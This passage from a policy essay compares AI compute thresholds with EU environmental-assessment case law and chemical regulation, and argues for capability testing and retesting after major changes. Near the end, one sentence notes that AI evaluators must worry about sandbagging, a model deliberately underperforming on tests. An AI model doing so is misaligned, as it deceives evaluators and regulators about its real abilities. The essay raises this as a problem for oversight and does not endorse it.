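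Projects on the first list always need an assessment. They include nuclear power stations, motorways, and airports with a runway of at least 2,100 metres. For projects on the second list, such as urban developments and flood defences, national authorities decide whether an assessment is necessary, a step called screening. They can examine each project individually, set thresholds, or do both. The authority normally has 90 days to decide once the developer has supplied the information.

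Governments soon tried to use thresholds to exempt many projects at once. In the Kraaijeveld case of 1996, which concerned Dutch dykes, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a government can't set its thresholds so high that practically every project of a certain type is exempt. According to InforMEA's summary, the one exception is when all the excluded projects, viewed as a whole, are unlikely to have significant effects.

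Three years later, in *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland*, the Court ruled that thresholds based on size alone break the law. Governments must also consider a project's nature and location, because even a small project can do serious damage in the wrong place. A hypothetical 5-hectare car park on a rare wetland may destroy more than a 50-hectare one on an old industrial site. The Court has applied the same reasoning to other single criteria. For example, it ruled against Spain for assessing urban developments only when they were outside towns.

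Even for airports, projects below the fixed line aren't automatically exempt. Estates Gazette summarises a case about the airport at Bolzano in Italy, where the runway was shorter than 2,100 metres. The Court held that Italy couldn't exempt the project unless a comprehensive examination had shown that significant effects were unlikely.

The Court also dealt with developers who divide a project to stay below a threshold. Suppose assessment starts at 50 hectares and a company applies to dig peat on three neighbouring sites of 45 hectares each. No site reaches the threshold, but together they cover 135 hectares. The Court's rulings require authorities to consider the combined effects, so that splitting a project doesn't exempt all of it from assessment. In a later judgment, on test drilling in Austria, the Court added that authorities must also consider other kinds of project nearby.

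American compute thresholds would do badly under these rules. A law that exempts every model below 10^26 FLOP relies on size alone, so to pass the Kraaijeveld test, its supporters would have to show that the exempt models, taken together, are unlikely to be dangerous. They could not show this in the earlier invented example, where 3 of the 30 models below 10^26 FLOP were dangerous. The claim is also hard to defend for real models, because Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP.

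No court is likely to impose this test on an American state. The Court of Justice could impose it because EU law has an overriding aim, to assess every project likely to have significant effects, and national thresholds are only a means to that aim. A statute that defines a frontier model only as one above 10^26 FLOP gives a court no wider aim by which to judge the threshold. Legislators who want the same protection have to write it into the statute, for instance by letting the regulator cover a smaller model that is probably dangerous.

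The rule against splitting would also need some adaptation for AI. A sensible version would add up the compute of several training runs that lead to one model, or of small models that a company designed to work together, but not of everything the company trains.

European courts have also ruled that when permission comes in several steps, the assessment must normally happen before the main decision. The authorities may postpone it only for effects that they couldn't identify earlier. Forecasting a model's abilities before training and testing them afterwards would follow the same rule.

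### Tonnage and compute measure different things

The risk from a chemical depends on how harmful it is and how much of it reaches people. In simplified form:

risk = hazard x exposure

REACH uses tonnage as a rough measure of exposure and toxicity tests to measure hazard. It needs both stages because a substance's exposure and hazard can't be inferred from each other.

Training compute is a rough measure of hazard because it indicates what a model may be able to do, and a capability test measures the same thing better. Once a regulator has a reliable test result, the compute count adds little, so the result should be able to remove duties that compute triggered. The endocrine programme matches this arrangement more closely than REACH does, because both of its tiers examine hazard and the better test prevails.

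Neither compute nor a capability test measures exposure. The nearest equivalent to tonnage would be the number of users, which is a poor guide to the risk that someone will use a model to make weapons. Regulators also get advance warning when a company plans to make another 1,000 tonnes of a chemical, because it has to build more plant first. They get no such warning with a model, because another million copies can be made at almost no cost.

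| Regime | What the first stage measures | What the second stage measures | What reopens the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| REACH | Exposure, roughly | Hazard | A higher tonnage band |
| Endocrine programme | Hazard, roughly | Hazard, with the dose that causes harm | The review of each pesticide every 15 years |
| Environmental assessment | Size, type and location | The effects of the whole project | A significant change or extension |
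| Two-stage AI regime | Hazard, roughly | Hazard, for a given set-up | New tools, fine-tuning or more inference, if the law says so |

A chemical's properties don't change after it is tested. Scientists may discover new effects, but a solvent that didn't damage rats' livers in 2010 won't start doing so because other technology has improved. An AI model can gain abilities from new software without any change to its weights, so its test results can become outdated in a way that a toxicity study doesn't.

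Environmental assessment is the better precedent for retesting a model after a major change. A builder who gets permission for a short runway and later wants to extend it may need a new assessment, even though the original airport passed. Unlike an airport's owner, however, the developer of an open model doesn't control who extends it.

Rats also don't know what an experiment is for, so toxicologists, unlike AI evaluators, needn't worry about sandbagging.

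AI regulators can test faster than chemical regulators. A 90-day rat study takes at least 90 days, but evaluators can run many copies of a model at once and finish most tests within weeks. If an AI agency took as long with its first batch of models as EPA took with 52 chemicals, the results would cover models that nobody had used for years. A deadline like the 90 days for environmental screening would help, provided that the developer's safeguards stay in place if the agency misses it.
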